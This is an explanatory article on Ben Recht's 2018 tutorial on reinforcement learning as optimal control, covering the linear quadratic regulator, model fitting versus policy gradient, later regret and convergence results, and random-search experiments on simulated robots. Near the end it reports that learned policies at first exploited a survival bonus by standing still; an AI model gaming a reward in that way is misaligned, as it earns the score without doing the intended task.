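# Ben Recht's ICML 2018 tutorial "Optimization Perspectives on Learning to Control"

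## The tutorial and its view of reinforcement learning as control

Reinforcement learning (RL) is the branch of machine learning that studies how to use past data to act on a system so that the total reward is high. Examples include a program that learns Go by playing it and one that learns to run the cooling in a server room. Control theory, an older engineering discipline, studies much the same problem but usually starts from an equation for how the system behaves. On 10 July 2018, Ben Recht, an optimization researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, gave a tutorial called *Optimization Perspectives on Learning to Control* at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Stockholm. It covered what the two fields could learn from each other.

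Recht came to RL from other fields. In the slides for a later MIT lecture, *From Learning and Control to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), he lists four graduate courses that changed his thinking: estimation, statistical learning theory, complex systems and convex optimization. The publication index dblp lists papers of his on tuning machine learning systems and on how well image classifiers perform when their data shift. It also lists him as a co-editor of the 2020 proceedings of Learning for Dynamics and Control, a conference on the overlap between learning and control.

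In his abstract in the ICML programme, Recht wrote that interest in applying learning to robots, self-driving cars and unmanned aircraft had revived, but that it was still unclear which machine learning tools suited such uncertain environments. He said he would cover how to learn a model of a system, how to use data to reach a goal in good time, how accurate a model needs to be for control, and how to gather new information safely. The opening closely follows his abstract for *The statistical foundations of learning to control*, a talk he gave in Wisconsin in autumn 2017. There he wrote more bluntly that simple baselines would expose "shortcomings of existing reinforcement learning methodology".

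The tutorial is available as a video, and its argument also appears in several written sources. Recht published a fourteen-part blog series, *An Outsider's Tour of Reinforcement Learning*, between January and June 2018. He condensed it into a survey, *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which he posted on 25 June, two weeks before the conference in Stockholm, and revised that November. Slides are also available from a similar lecture, *reinforcement learning through the optimization lens*, which Recht gave at the RegML 2018 school. David Abel, an RL researcher at Brown University who attended the tutorial, summarized it in *ICML 2018 Notes* (2018), the closest thing to a transcript.

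Recht opened both lectures by defining RL as the study of using past data to improve the future manipulation of a dynamical system, then suggesting that this was a definition of control theory. He joked that which field contains the other depends on whether your department has an "E", for engineering, in its name. On the RegML slides, he described control engineers as working with continuous quantities and going from a model to an action, and RL researchers as working with discrete quantities and going from data to an action.

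### From a cooling problem to a learning problem

In the survey, Recht works out a small version of one of his examples, the server room. Three heat sources each have a cooling device. The *state* $x_t$ is the list of three temperatures at time $t$, and the *action* $u_t$ is the list of three cooler settings. The *disturbance* $e_t$ is random variation, such as a sudden burst of computing. The *dynamics* are the rule $f$ that turns the state, action and disturbance into the next state. Each source's next temperature is 1.01 times its present one, plus 0.01 times that of each neighbour, plus the effect of its cooler. If all three sources are one degree above the desired level and the coolers are off, the next readings are 1.02, 1.03 and 1.02 degrees above that level, and the temperatures keep rising.

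The *reward* is a score for each time step, high when the temperatures are near their target and the coolers draw little power. (Control engineers usually minimize a cost instead, which is the same thing with the sign flipped.) A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule that turns everything observed so far, the trajectory $\tau_t$ of past states and actions, into the next action. Optimal control then asks for the policy that solves

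$$\text{maximize}\;\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{N} R(x_t,u_t)\right] \quad\text{subject to}\quad u_t=\pi(\tau_t)\;\;\text{and}\;\; x_{t+1}=f(x_t,u_t,e_t),$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the disturbances. The unknown is a policy and not a fixed schedule of cooler settings because disturbances would soon make any schedule stale. A policy gets to look at the thermometers first.

An engineer who knows $f$ can solve this problem with standard methods. In *Total Control* (2018), the second part of the blog, Recht half-jokingly advises the reader to write the problem down and call a favourite solver, and adds that engineers do solve a large set of control problems this way. Without $f$, the solver can't be used, and someone has to learn about the system by acting on it. Recht uses "RL" to mean simply optimal control with unknown dynamics. How much is unknown depends on the system. A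 few calibration runs supply the missing numbers for a quadrotor, a small four-propeller aircraft, but for a data center with heat flowing between the machines, it may be hard to write down a formula at all.

According to Abel's record of the tutorial, Recht laid out three options for the data center: model the physics in full, identify a coarse model and plan with it, or use no model. He did not dismiss the last option. By his figure, 95% of industrial control applications use PID controllers, which react only to the present error, its running total and its rate of change.

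RL researchers mostly study the problem as a game with rules based on loose precedent, as Recht remarks in *A Game of Chance to You to Him Is One of Real Skill* (2018). The learner submits a policy and a horizon $L$, the number of steps to run. A simulator or a real machine runs the policy and returns the trajectory and its rewards. The learner may use everything seen so far to devise the next policy. Each time step counts as one sample, so $m$ runs of length $L$ use $mL$ samples. For example, twenty trials of the server room at a hundred steps each use 2,000. In the survey, Recht separates this *episodic* setting from adaptive control, a harder problem in which the learner gets a single unbroken run and must do well while still learning.

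Recht's writing leaves open whether the best method is the one that reaches some level of reward with the fewest samples or the one that earns the most reward from a fixed number of samples. According to Abel's notes, he chose the second criterion in Stockholm, where the goal was to build the controller with the smallest error given $N$ trajectories of length $T$. This treats data as scarce, which is right for a real server room but less obviously right for a simulator that can run all night.

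Control engineers have for years used a similar method, called iterative learning control, for machines that repeat one task. Recht says it typically needs no more than a few dozen repetitions to exceed human performance, while RL needs millions of training examples. He notes that the comparison is uneven because iterative learning control starts from a reasonable model. RL researchers train on simulators built from known equations but hide those equations from the learner. Recht wanted to know whether a rough model would be enough to reduce the number of trials.

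### Three families of methods

The most direct approach is to fit a model. The learner feeds the coolers random settings, logs the temperatures, and finds the function $\varphi$ that predicts each next state with the smallest total squared error, $\sum_t \lVert x_{t+1}-\varphi(x_t,u_t)\rVert^2$. Control engineers call this system identification. For the server room with a linear $\varphi$, this means estimating eighteen numbers, nine for how the temperatures affect one another and nine for how the coolers affect them. The learner then computes the best policy for $\varphi$ as if $\varphi$ were the real system, which Recht calls nominal control. He admits that this solves the wrong problem, since the fitted model is not the real system. If the two are close, the policy may still work well.

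Approximate dynamic programming skips the model and estimates how good each action is. Its central object is the Q-function: $Q(x,u)$ is the highest total reward one can expect from state $x$ if the first action is $u$ and every later action is the best available. Anyone who has $Q$ can act well by picking the action with the largest value. Bellman's equation links the values together. An action is worth its immediate reward plus the worth of the best action in the state that follows:

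$$Q(x,u)=R(x,u)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_e\Big[\max_{u'}Q\big(f(x,u,e),u'\big)\Big].$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Although $f$ appears in the formula, the learner doesn't need to know it, because the system supplies the next state. Q-learning, the best-known method of this kind, starts from a guess and after every observed step moves $Q(x_t,u_t)$ slightly towards $R(x_t,u_t)+\gamma\max_{u'}Q(x_{t+1},u')$. RL researchers call such methods model-free. Recht objects to the term because the learner still has to assume some shape for $Q$, which is also a modelling assumption. He also objects to the discount factor, which researchers add for mathematical convenience and then have to tune.

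Direct policy search does away with $Q$ as well. The learner picks a form for the policy, say nine numbers that turn three temperatures into three cooler settings, runs it, and changes the numbers according to the reward. With $f$ unknown it cannot calculate which change would help, so it adds randomness and watches what happens. If $z$ is whatever the learner randomizes, drawn from a distribution $p(z;\vartheta)$ with adjustable parameters $\vartheta$, then

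$$\nabla_\vartheta\,\mathbb{E}[R(z)]=\mathbb{E}\big[R(z)\,\nabla_\vartheta\log p(z;\vartheta)\big].$$

The right-hand side is an average that the learner can estimate by sampling. The learner draws a $z$, observes its reward, computes the product being averaged, and moves $\vartheta$ a little in the resulting direction. Policy gradient methods apply this with random actions. Random search instead perturbs the policy's parameters, an idea that Recht traces to a 1963 paper by L. A. Rastrigin, whose main example was balancing an inverted pendulum. Such methods take a few lines of code and run on almost any problem. But because the learner observes only rewards, single estimates of the direction vary widely, and it may need a great many runs to average out the noise. On his blog, Recht called policy gradient his least favourite approach.

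Recht does not treat deep RL as a separate family of methods. A method is deep if it uses a neural network for $\varphi$, $Q$ or the policy. Recht holds that the algorithmic ideas stay the same, though he concedes that the mathematics of convergence changes and that Q-learning with a network may never converge. This classification is hard to fault, but it leaves much about performance open, because networks let these methods handle inputs such as camera images and Go boards, and a ranking of methods without networks may not hold once networks are added.

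### The Linearization Principle

Recht justifies leaving the networks out with a rule of thumb from *The Linearization Principle*, part three of the blog, which he repeated in Stockholm. The rule is that a learning method that "does crazy things when restricted to linear models" will do crazy things on complicated nonlinear ones too. He compares this to SAT solvers, which look for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions. The task is easy with two variables in each condition (2SAT) and far harder with three (3SAT). Solving 2SAT proves nothing about 3SAT, but if a 3SAT solver takes exponential time on 2SAT, something is wrong with it. Similarly, a learning method must pass the linear test to be broadly useful, but passing is not sufficient.

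His most telling example comes from supervised learning, where a program learns to predict labels. He and four colleagues had found that Adam, a popular algorithm for training neural networks, gave consistently worse test error than plain stochastic gradient descent, but they could not tell why from the benchmarks. On linear models with more parameters than data points, they could work out exactly which solution Adam reaches. They then built simple cases in which gradient descent predicts perfectly and Adam does no better than guessing. The linear case explained a failure that had already been seen on real networks. Recht's use of the principle in RL is more ambitious, because he expects linear failures to predict nonlinear ones before they are seen.

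Recht proposes the linear quadratic regulator (LQR) as the linear test for RL. Its dynamics are $x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+e_t$, and its cost is quadratic in the state and the action. The server room is an example. An engineer who knows the matrices $A$ and $B$ can compute the best policy exactly, so every learner can be compared against it.

One could object that LQR is an unfair test because the system has exactly the form that model fitting assumes. Recht reports that researchers who prefer model-free methods argue that it is often easier to find a policy for one task than to fit a general model of the system. That advantage appears only when the dynamics are complicated and a good policy is simple, and in LQR both are simple. A method meant for walking robots could therefore look wasteful on an LQR problem with three thermometers and still be the right choice for its intended use.

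Recht defends LQR in *The Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2018), and again in the survey, by appealing to engineering practice. Many machines behave linearly over the range in which people run them, and engineers go to great lengths to make them do so. Designers have to make up a cost function anyway, so they may as well pick a quadratic one, which makes the problem easy to solve even if it looks artificial. LQR also keeps important features of harder problems. For instance, one can compute the actions efficiently by working backwards in time, and a single fixed policy is nearly optimal over long horizons. In the survey he adds that LQR is useful for benchmarking because it is easy to write down new instances and relatively easy to tell how well any method could possibly do. He grants that LQR cannot express even some simple things, such as the limit on how much force a quadrotor's rotors can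 produce.

This argument is a better reply to the charge that LQR is a toy than to the charge that it favours one side. Recht's analogy suggests how far the principle applies. Taking exponential time on 2SAT is a serious flaw in a general SAT solver, but a solver can reasonably be somewhat slower than a program written specially for 2SAT. By that standard, LQR counts against a model-free method only if the method fails outright or needs vastly more data, rather than trailing by a modest factor. Whether the ranking of methods carries over to nonlinear systems is a question for experiment, so Recht tried random search on simulated walking robots.

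### Why Recht cared

Recht was motivated partly by suspicion. In *Make It Happen*, which opened the blog series, he listed feats then credited to deep RL, from playing Go and Atari games to saving energy in data centers. He wrote that audacious claims in press releases made him wary, and more so once other researchers questioned whether the results could be reproduced. Yet he wanted more people to work on RL. A program that summarizes data can do little harm, and researchers can check a program's predictions against new data, but a program that acts changes the world it is learning from, and its failures can be catastrophic. In the survey, he has self-driving vehicles and agile robots in mind and mentions the loss of human life. Control engineers already had tools for guaranteeing that a system stays within safe limits, and he thought RL researchers should borrow them.

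According to Abel, Recht ended the tutorial by proposing a new name for the joint field, "actionable intelligence", and asking that its systems be trustable, scalable and predictable. Near the end of the survey, Recht writes that any machine learning system "unleashed in feedback with humans" is a reinforcement learning system, and he includes the software that social networks use to keep people engaged. As a description of the problem engineers face, this follows from his definition, because the users are part of the dynamics and nobody knows $f$. What a news feed shows today affects what people click tomorrow, and so the data for its next version. But the claim is too strong as a description of algorithms, since the engineers may have trained the feed only to predict clicks, without using any RL method.

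## What theory says about learning with and without a model

In the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), Recht's linear test for learning methods, the state $x_t$ is a list of $d$ numbers and the action $u_t$ a list of $p$ numbers. The engineer wants to keep the long-run average of a quadratic cost low:

$$\text{cost}_t = x_t^\top W_x\,x_t+u_t^\top W_u\,u_t,\qquad x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+e_t .$$

The matrix $W_x$ sets the penalty for straying from the target, and $W_u$ sets the penalty for acting. Control engineers call these weights $Q$ and $R$, but those letters would clash with the Q-function and the reward here. In the server room, $A$ describes how heat persists and spreads, and $B$ describes the effect of the coolers.

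### The solution for known dynamics

For an engineer who knows $A$ and $B$, the best long-run policy is $u_t=-Kx_t$, a fixed matrix times the state, with

$$K=(W_u+B^\top MB)^{-1}B^\top MA,$$
$$M=W_x+A^\top MA-A^\top MB\,(W_u+B^\top MB)^{-1}B^\top MA .$$

The equation for $M$ is the Riccati equation, which standard linear algebra software solves quickly. Under the best policy, the remaining cost from state $x$ is $x^\top Mx$ plus a constant due to the noise. Recht notes in the survey that noise raises the cost but does not change which action is best.

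The one-dimensional case shows where the formulas come from. Suppose the total cost from state $x$ onward is $mx^2$. The best action $u$ minimizes $w_uu^2+m(ax+bu)^2$, the cost of the action plus the total cost from the next state onward. Setting the derivative to zero gives $u=-kx$ with $k=abm/(w_u+b^2m)$. Substituting this action and adding the current state's cost, $w_xx^2$, must give $mx^2$, so $m=w_x+a^2m\,w_u/(w_u+b^2m)$. The solution is the positive root of this quadratic equation in $m$.

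Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) point out in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* that, without noise, the optimal policy also steers the system to its target, because the remaining cost falls at every step by exactly that step's cost. This guarantee holds only if the engineer computed $K$ from the true $A$ and $B$.

### What a wrong model can do

If a single heat source has $a=1.01$ and $b=1$, its temperature rises by 1% a step when the cooler is off. With a state cost of 1 and a control cost of 1000, which penalizes power use heavily, the Riccati equation gives $m\approx 43.9$ and a gain of $k\approx 0.042$. Under this policy each temperature is $1.01-0.042=0.968$ times the last, plus noise, so deviations decay.

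Suppose a learner with little data estimates $a$ as 0.95, an error of 6%. According to this model the source cools by itself, and because power is so expensive, the best response is to do very little, with a gain of about 0.009. On the real source the multiplier is $1.01-0.009=1.001$, so the temperature grows without limit and the cost, which would be finite with the correct $a$, is infinite. The temperature doubles only about every 600 steps, so a ten-step trial would show nothing wrong.

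In the survey, Recht describes this failure and offers as a remedy *Coarse-ID control*, which he developed with colleagues. *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Dean, Mania and colleagues, 2017) works it out for LQR. The learner fits a rough model by least squares, as in nominal control, then uses prior knowledge or statistics to bound the model's error. Finally, it solves a robust optimization problem to find a policy that performs acceptably on every system within that bound.

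For the single heat source, suppose the learner knows that its estimate of 0.95 may be off by 0.08 either way. The true $a$ could then be as high as 1.03. The gain with the lowest worst-case cost is about 0.072, which keeps the multiplier below 0.96 throughout the range. On the real source, this policy's cost is about 17% above the optimum because it guards against the whole range. Nominal control on the same data would have failed completely.

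For the general case, Recht's survey bounds the relative cost gap, the fraction by which the learned policy costs more than the best one:

$$\text{relative cost gap}=\hat J/J_\star-1=\tilde O\big(\sqrt{(d+p)/T}\,\big).$$

Here $\hat J$ is the long-run cost of the learned policy, $J_\star$ is the long-run cost of the best policy, and $T$ is the number of time steps the learner observed. $\tilde O$ hides logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the system. By this formula, halving the relative gap between the two costs takes about four times as much data. The hidden constants can be large, so the formula is more useful for seeing how the need for data grows than for planning an experiment.

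### Estimating values takes more equations

A learner can also estimate the cost to come directly, without estimating $A$ and $B$, because this cost is known to be quadratic. For temporal differencing, a standard method that fits a value function to successive observed states and costs, Recht reports an error of order $\sqrt{d^2/T}$. When $p$ is no larger than $d$, reaching a given error takes roughly $d$ times as much data as it does under the Coarse-ID bound.

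Recht attributes the difference to how much information each method gets from an observation. Each time step provides $d$ equations for fitting a model, one for each entry of the next state, but only one for fitting a value function. In the server room, the model has 18 unknown numbers, so fitting it at three equations a step requires at least six steps. A quadratic Q-function of three temperatures and three cooler settings has 21 unknown coefficients, so fitting it requires at least 21 steps. With a hundred temperatures and a hundred coolers, the minimum is 200 steps for the model and 20,100 for the Q-function.

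The counting is suggestive, but Recht concedes that comparing worst-case upper bounds "is certainly not valid". An upper bound limits how badly a method can do, and it may be loose because the proof is weak. The two bounds also measure different things, since the Coarse-ID bound is on the cost of a finished policy and the temporal differencing bound is on the accuracy of a value estimate, which the learner must still turn into a policy.

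### Why policy gradient is noisy

The identity behind policy gradient, which Recht calls the log-likelihood trick, comes from multiplying and dividing by $p$, the density of the random choice $z$ with parameters $\vartheta$:

$$\nabla_\vartheta\!\int\! R\,p\,dz=\int\! R\,\frac{\nabla_\vartheta p}{p}\,p\,dz=\mathbb{E}\big[R(z)\,\nabla_\vartheta\log p(z;\vartheta)\big].$$

In a control problem, $z$ is a whole trajectory. Its probability is a product of terms for the dynamics and terms for the randomized policy. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the dynamics terms have zero gradient because they do not contain $\vartheta$. The learner can therefore estimate the gradient without knowing the dynamics.

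The only derivative left in the formula is that of $\log p$, a function the learner chose. The learner sees values of the reward $R$ but not its derivative, so Recht classifies policy gradient, despite its name, as derivative-free optimization. He argues that such methods are necessarily less effective than methods that compute gradients, especially when the function values are noisy.

Recht's smallest example has no dynamics. The cost is $R(u)=\lVert u\rVert^2$, and the learner draws $u$ from a normal distribution with mean $\vartheta$ and variance $\sigma^2$ in each of $d$ directions. The best mean is $\vartheta=0$. Suppose the learner is already there, with $d=100$ and $\sigma=1$, so the true gradient is zero. Its one-sample estimate of the gradient is $\lVert u\rVert^2u$. A typical $u$ has length about 10, so the estimate has length about 1000 and points in a random direction. The learner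 would have to average about a million samples to bring the length down to 1.

Practitioners reduce this noise by subtracting a *baseline*, such as the average reward, which leaves the average of the estimate unchanged. Here the average cost is 100, and subtracting it cuts the estimate's typical length to about 140. Bringing that length down to 1 by averaging then takes about 20,000 samples, which is fifty times fewer than without a baseline but still a lot for finding that no change is necessary.

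Away from the optimum, the typical length without a baseline is of order $\sigma d^{1.5}+\sigma^{-1}d^{0.5}\lVert\vartheta\rVert^2$. (The survey omits the square on $\lVert\vartheta\rVert$.) Reducing the randomness $\sigma$ shrinks the first term but increases the second, so tuning $\sigma$ cannot remove the problem.

Random search does much better on this example in the form Recht gives in the survey, which tries each perturbation in both directions and takes the difference in cost. At $\vartheta=0$ the two costs are equal, so the estimate is exactly zero. On a real machine, different disturbances would affect the two runs, so the costs would not cancel completely. Even so, the example is stronger evidence against one-sided estimates than against model-free methods as a group.

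### Nominal control after 2018

In the survey, Recht wrote that nominal control seems to work well in industry, and he called finding reasonable assumptions under which it gives a stable system a great open problem. Mania, Tu and Recht (2019) supplied such assumptions in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*. If the errors in $A$ and $B$ are at most $\varepsilon$, and $\varepsilon$ is below a threshold that depends on the system, the nominal policy is stable and its extra cost is at most a constant times $\varepsilon^2$. The earlier bound on the extra cost of robust control was proportional to $\varepsilon$. Since $\varepsilon$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$ with $N$ samples, the extra cost of nominal control shrinks like $1/N$ instead of $1/\sqrt N$.

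The single heat source follows the same pattern. Estimating $a$ as 1.00 instead of 1.01 raises the long-run cost by about 7%. An estimate of 1.005, half as far off, raises it by less than 2%.

Mania and colleagues stress that their guarantee for nominal control requires a much smaller $\varepsilon$, and so a much more accurate model, than the guarantee for robust control. They conclude that robustness matters when uncertainty is moderate. Both guarantees are conservative. By the formula they quote from Dean and colleagues, the robust guarantee for the single heat source covers errors up to about 0.006, whereas nominal control stays stable until the estimate is about 0.05 too low. Mania and colleagues' result strengthens Recht's case for fitting models but weakens the case for Coarse-ID control as the default, since a learner with plenty of data does better without the safety margin.

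It also helped with adaptive control, the single-run setting, where theorists measure *regret*, the total cost over $T$ steps minus the best policy's total cost. A nominal learner can add random noise of variance $s$ to its actions so that it keeps learning. The noise adds about $Ts$ to the total cost. The squared model error is then about $1/(sT)$, which adds about $1/s$ over $T$ steps. Choosing $s=1/\sqrt T$ balances the two and gives regret of order $\sqrt T$. With the older guarantee, proportional to $\varepsilon$, the same calculation gives $T^{2/3}$. Recht had written in the survey that nobody had found an adaptive method for LQR that was both efficient to run and optimal in cost.

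Simchowitz and Foster (2020), in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*, showed that no method can improve on $\sqrt T$ in general. Under the policy $u=-kx$, the data reveal only the multiplier $a-bk$. Raising $b$ by a small $\delta$ and $a$ by $k\delta$ leaves the data unchanged but changes the best gain. A learner can tell such systems apart only by departing from the policy it estimates to be best, which worsens performance. They also proved the $\varepsilon^2$ law under the weaker condition that some linear policy stabilizes the system. For theorists, these results nearly settle whether LQR needs clever exploration, since it is enough to fit a model, act as if it were correct, and add a little noise.

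*Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR* (Vignola, Zeilinger and Lee, 2026) describes when exceptions arise. If there is no penalty on control, the best gain for the single heat source is $a/b$, which cancels the state exactly. The systems that the learner cannot tell apart then all have the same ratio $a/b$, and so the same best gain, which means the learner does not need to distinguish them. In such cases, nominal control with a short exploratory phase achieves regret of order $\log^2T$, provided that the learner starts with a stabilizing policy and rough bounds on the system. Regret is still of order $\sqrt T$ for a server room with unknown $A$ and $B$ and a penalty on power use.

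### A comparison that uses lower bounds

Proving that one method needs more data than another requires an upper bound for the better method and a lower bound for the worse one. Tu and Recht (2018) made such a comparison a few months after the tutorial, in *The Gap Between Model-Based and Model-Free Methods on the Linear Quadratic Regulator*. They proved that, for evaluating a fixed policy, fitting a model always beats temporal differencing once there is enough data, and that the advantage can be a factor of $d$ or more.

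For finding a policy, they compared nominal control with policy gradient over $N$ runs of $L$ steps each. They let policy gradient use the exact value function as a baseline, or the exact *advantage function*, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average action in that state. A real learner would have to estimate these functions. The table shows how the extra cost grows, ignoring constants, on a simple family of systems. The last column divides each entry by the one for nominal control, for $d=10$, $p=5$ and $L=100$.

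| Method | Extra cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal control | $dp/N$ | 1 |
| Policy gradient, effectively no baseline | $L^2pd^3/N$ | 1,000,000 |
| Policy gradient, exact value function | $Lpd^2/N$ | 1,000 |
| Policy gradient, exact advantage function | $p^2d/N$ | 5 |

Tu and Recht also proved that no method can beat $dp/N$ on this family by more than a constant factor. This is the best theoretical support for the tutorial's ranking, and it removes the objection about comparing upper bounds. But the family is narrow. The objective doesn't penalize control, the system is stable without control, and the best action cancels the part of the next state that depends on the present one. They chose this family because they could prove that policy gradient converges there. The results hold only as $N$ goes to infinity and for one schedule of step sizes. The last row also suggests that much of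 the gap comes from noise in the gradient estimate, which better baselines might reduce.

The size of the gap depends on the kind of problem. For problems with finite lists of states and actions, Tu and Recht report that the best known model-free guarantees were worse only in their dependence on the horizon. They also cite a family of problems with special structure, for which Sun and colleagues proved that any model-free method needs exponentially more data.

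### Policy gradient reaches the optimum

Policy gradient might have failed on LQR altogether. The cost is not a convex function of $K$: two policies can both be stable while the policy halfway between them is unstable and has infinite cost. On such a landscape a method that only moves downhill could get stuck. Fazel, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, a paper at the same ICML as the tutorial, proved that it does not. Their key inequality is

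$$C(K)-C(K^\star)\le\lambda\,\lVert\nabla C(K)\rVert^2,$$

where $C(K)$ is the cost of a policy, $K^\star$ is the best policy and $\lambda$ is a constant for the system. Wherever the slope is zero, the policy must be optimal. They showed that a learner can get close to the optimum from simulated runs alone, in a number of runs that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem and the accuracy it wants. Their learner perturbs the policy's parameters, so in Recht's terms it uses random search.

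The proof assumes that the starting state varies in every direction, that no noise enters afterwards, and that the learner begins with a stable policy. For the single heat source, a stable policy has a gain between 0.01 and 2.01, so the learner cannot begin with the cooler off. Model fitting does not need a stable start if the runs are short and the system can restart. *Sample Complexity of Linear Quadratic Regulator Without Initial Stability* (2025) addresses learning without a stable start.

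Convergence counts against any claim that model-free search breaks down on linear problems, but it doesn't establish how much data the search needs. Theorists have considerably narrowed the gap with model-based methods on that question. *(Cheap) Stochastic Policy Gradient Converges with High Probability for Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Li and Xie, 2026) reviews this progress. Early analyses of gradient methods required on the order of $1/\epsilon^5$ interactions to come within $\epsilon$ of the optimal cost. Later analyses reduced this to $1/\epsilon^2$, then $1/\epsilon^{3/2}$, and finally about $1/\epsilon$. Li and Xie's version of policy gradient updates after only a few interactions, stays stable throughout with high probability, and still needs only about $1/\epsilon$ interactions in total. Like the earlier methods, it must start from a stable policy.

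Mania and colleagues showed that nominal control also needs about $1/\epsilon$ samples. Models therefore no longer have an advantage on LQR in how the data requirement grows with accuracy. Any remaining advantage would be in the dependence on dimension and the size of the constants, which the newer upper bounds do not settle.

Without noise, however, model-based methods are still clearly better. Li and Xie acknowledge that, in their main setting, a learner can identify the system exactly from a fixed number of well-chosen interactions and then compute the best policy. They defend model-free methods by arguing that a model-based learner must collect a good deal of data before it improves at all and must do more computing between improvements. For three temperatures the computing is trivial, so this defence matters mainly for large systems.

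Song, Gros and Iannelli (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Model-Free Policy Gradient Methods for Stochastic LQR via Robust Linear Regression*, reach the $1/\epsilon$ rate with noise, using two faster variants of policy gradient. Their learner reuses one set of records for every update, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. It estimates only the products that the update requires, such as $B^\top MA$, and never $A$ and $B$ themselves. But fitting a model would use the same records, and the method assumes that the learner can set the starting state at random and is given the size of the noise. Each record still yields a single equation, and the server room has 21 unknowns, as in Recht's comparison.

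## What the simulated experiments found

### Two linear problems

For the survey, Recht tested whether the methods rank on LQR problems as the theory predicts. His first test was the double integrator, a textbook problem in which a force pushes an object along a line. The state is the object's position and velocity. The goal is to bring the object to rest at a target one unit away without using much force. Each run lasted 10 steps, and Recht repeated every method with 10 random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices.

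Nominal control needed a single run. After ten steps of random pushes, the fitted model was correct to three digits and the policy was nearly optimal. Least-squares policy iteration (LSPI) did equally well with ten observations. It fits a Q-function to the data, switches to the policy that is best according to that function, and repeats. Policy gradient needed thousands of times as many samples as nominal control, although it had only two numbers to learn. Even then, it converged only when Recht subtracted the average past reward and used Adam to adjust the steps.

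Doing worse by a factor of thousands on such an easy problem is strong evidence against plain policy gradient, but not against every model-free method, since LSPI is also model-free. The test also favored model fitting, because the random pushes had a standard deviation of 1 and the disturbances only 0.01, so ten steps were enough to estimate the model accurately.

The second test used the server room, again weighting power use 1000 times as heavily as temperature. Nominal control often produced policies that failed to stabilize the system. Coarse-ID control, which allows for error in the model, was much more reliable. It did only slightly worse when Recht estimated the model's error from the data than when he supplied the true error.

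The model-free methods did worst, even with ten times as much data. LSPI did worse than random search, and Recht writes that this is probably because it needs a stabilizing policy at every iteration and a carefully tuned discount factor. *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (Mania, Guy and Recht, 2018) reports the opposite order over 100 runs of the same problem. There, LSPI stabilized the system with much less data than random search, though it started from a suitable policy. The order of the model-free methods therefore depends on the set-up. Nominal control needed orders of magnitude less data than either.

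### Random search on simulated robots

Around 2018, most researchers in continuous control tested their methods on a handful of tasks that OpenAI distributed for MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The learner has to make a simulated body move forward as far and as fast as it can. The bodies range from a simple swimmer to a humanoid with 22 degrees of freedom, which had a reputation as one of the hardest problems RL could solve.

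Most researchers trained neural networks for these tasks, but two results suggested that something simpler might do. Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI had trained networks with a form of random search that they called Evolution Strategies. Rajeswaran and colleagues had shown that linear policies were sufficient, using a variant of policy gradient to find them. Mania and colleagues combined the two ideas in Augmented Random Search (ARS). Its policy is a matrix $M$ that turns the state into an action. $M$ starts at zero, and each round has four steps:

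1. Draw $N$ random matrices $\delta_1,\dots,\delta_N$ of the same shape as $M$.
2. For each one, run the policies $M+\nu\delta_k$ and $M-\nu\delta_k$, where $\nu$ sets the size of the perturbation, and record the total rewards $r_k^+$ and $r_k^-$.
3. Rank the perturbations by the better of their two rewards and keep the best $b$.
4. Update the policy:

$$M\leftarrow M+\frac{\alpha}{b\,\sigma_R}\sum_{k=1}^{b}\big(r_k^+-r_k^-\big)\,\delta_k .$$

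Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of the $2b$ rewards. If adding $\delta_k$ gave a higher reward than subtracting it, $M$ moves in the direction of $\delta_k$, and otherwise it moves in the opposite direction.

Basic random search lacks the division by $\sigma_R$ and the selection in step 3. Rewards vary more as training goes on, because even a humanoid that runs well can fall early after a small change to its policy. So without the division, the steps on the humanoid task would have been a thousand times larger after 300 rounds than at the start. The third addition is to normalize the states by subtracting each entry's running average and dividing by its standard deviation. Otherwise an entry that ranges from 90 to 100 would affect the actions far more than one that ranges from −1 to 1. Mania and colleagues could not train the humanoid without this normalization.

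With ARS, they found a linear policy that earned 11,600 on the humanoid task, the highest reward they knew of and nearly twice the 6,000 that Salimans and colleagues had counted as success. They reported that ARS used at least 15 times less computation than Evolution Strategies, but their timings of 12 to 17 processor-hours for ARS and 197 to 240 for Evolution Strategies imply a factor of roughly 12 to 20.

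The table compares ARS with the best rival method that had a score available after the same number of simulator steps. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) is a deep RL method that reuses old data and rewards the policy for staying random. PPO and TRPO are policy gradient methods that limit how much each update can change the policy.

| Task | Simulator steps | ARS | Best rival (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
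| Swimmer | 1 million | 361 | 120 (TRPO) |
| Hopper | 1 million | 3047 | 2300 (PPO) |
| Hopper | 2 million | 3306 | 3000 (SAC) |
| HalfCheetah | 1 million | 2345 | 1900 (PPO) |
| HalfCheetah | 10 million | 5024 | 11,500 (SAC) |
| Walker2d | 1 million | 894 | 3500 (PPO) |
| Walker2d | 5 million | 4205 | 3500 (SAC) |
| Ant | 10 million | 2072 | 2500 (SAC) |

ARS was clearly competitive, but it did not get the best score on every task. On HalfCheetah, SAC scored more than twice as high. Mania and colleagues read the rivals' scores off graphs in earlier papers instead of rerunning the methods. In the conference version, *Simple random search of static linear policies is competitive for reinforcement learning*, they defend this by arguing that published scores show earlier work in the best light.

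### What counted as success

The usual rewards included a survival bonus on four of the six tasks. The humanoid got 5 points for every step on which it had not fallen, so standing still for 1000 steps earned about 5000 points. Other researchers had used success thresholds of 2500, which a motionless humanoid would easily pass, and 5280, which it would nearly reach.

ARS at first found policies that did just that, so Mania and colleagues removed the bonus during training and restored it for the final scores. They suggest that OpenAI had included the bonus to help randomized policies, which keep moving anyway. The change was reasonable, but it means ARS trained on a reward tailored to it, while the competing methods' scores presumably came from training on the standard reward.

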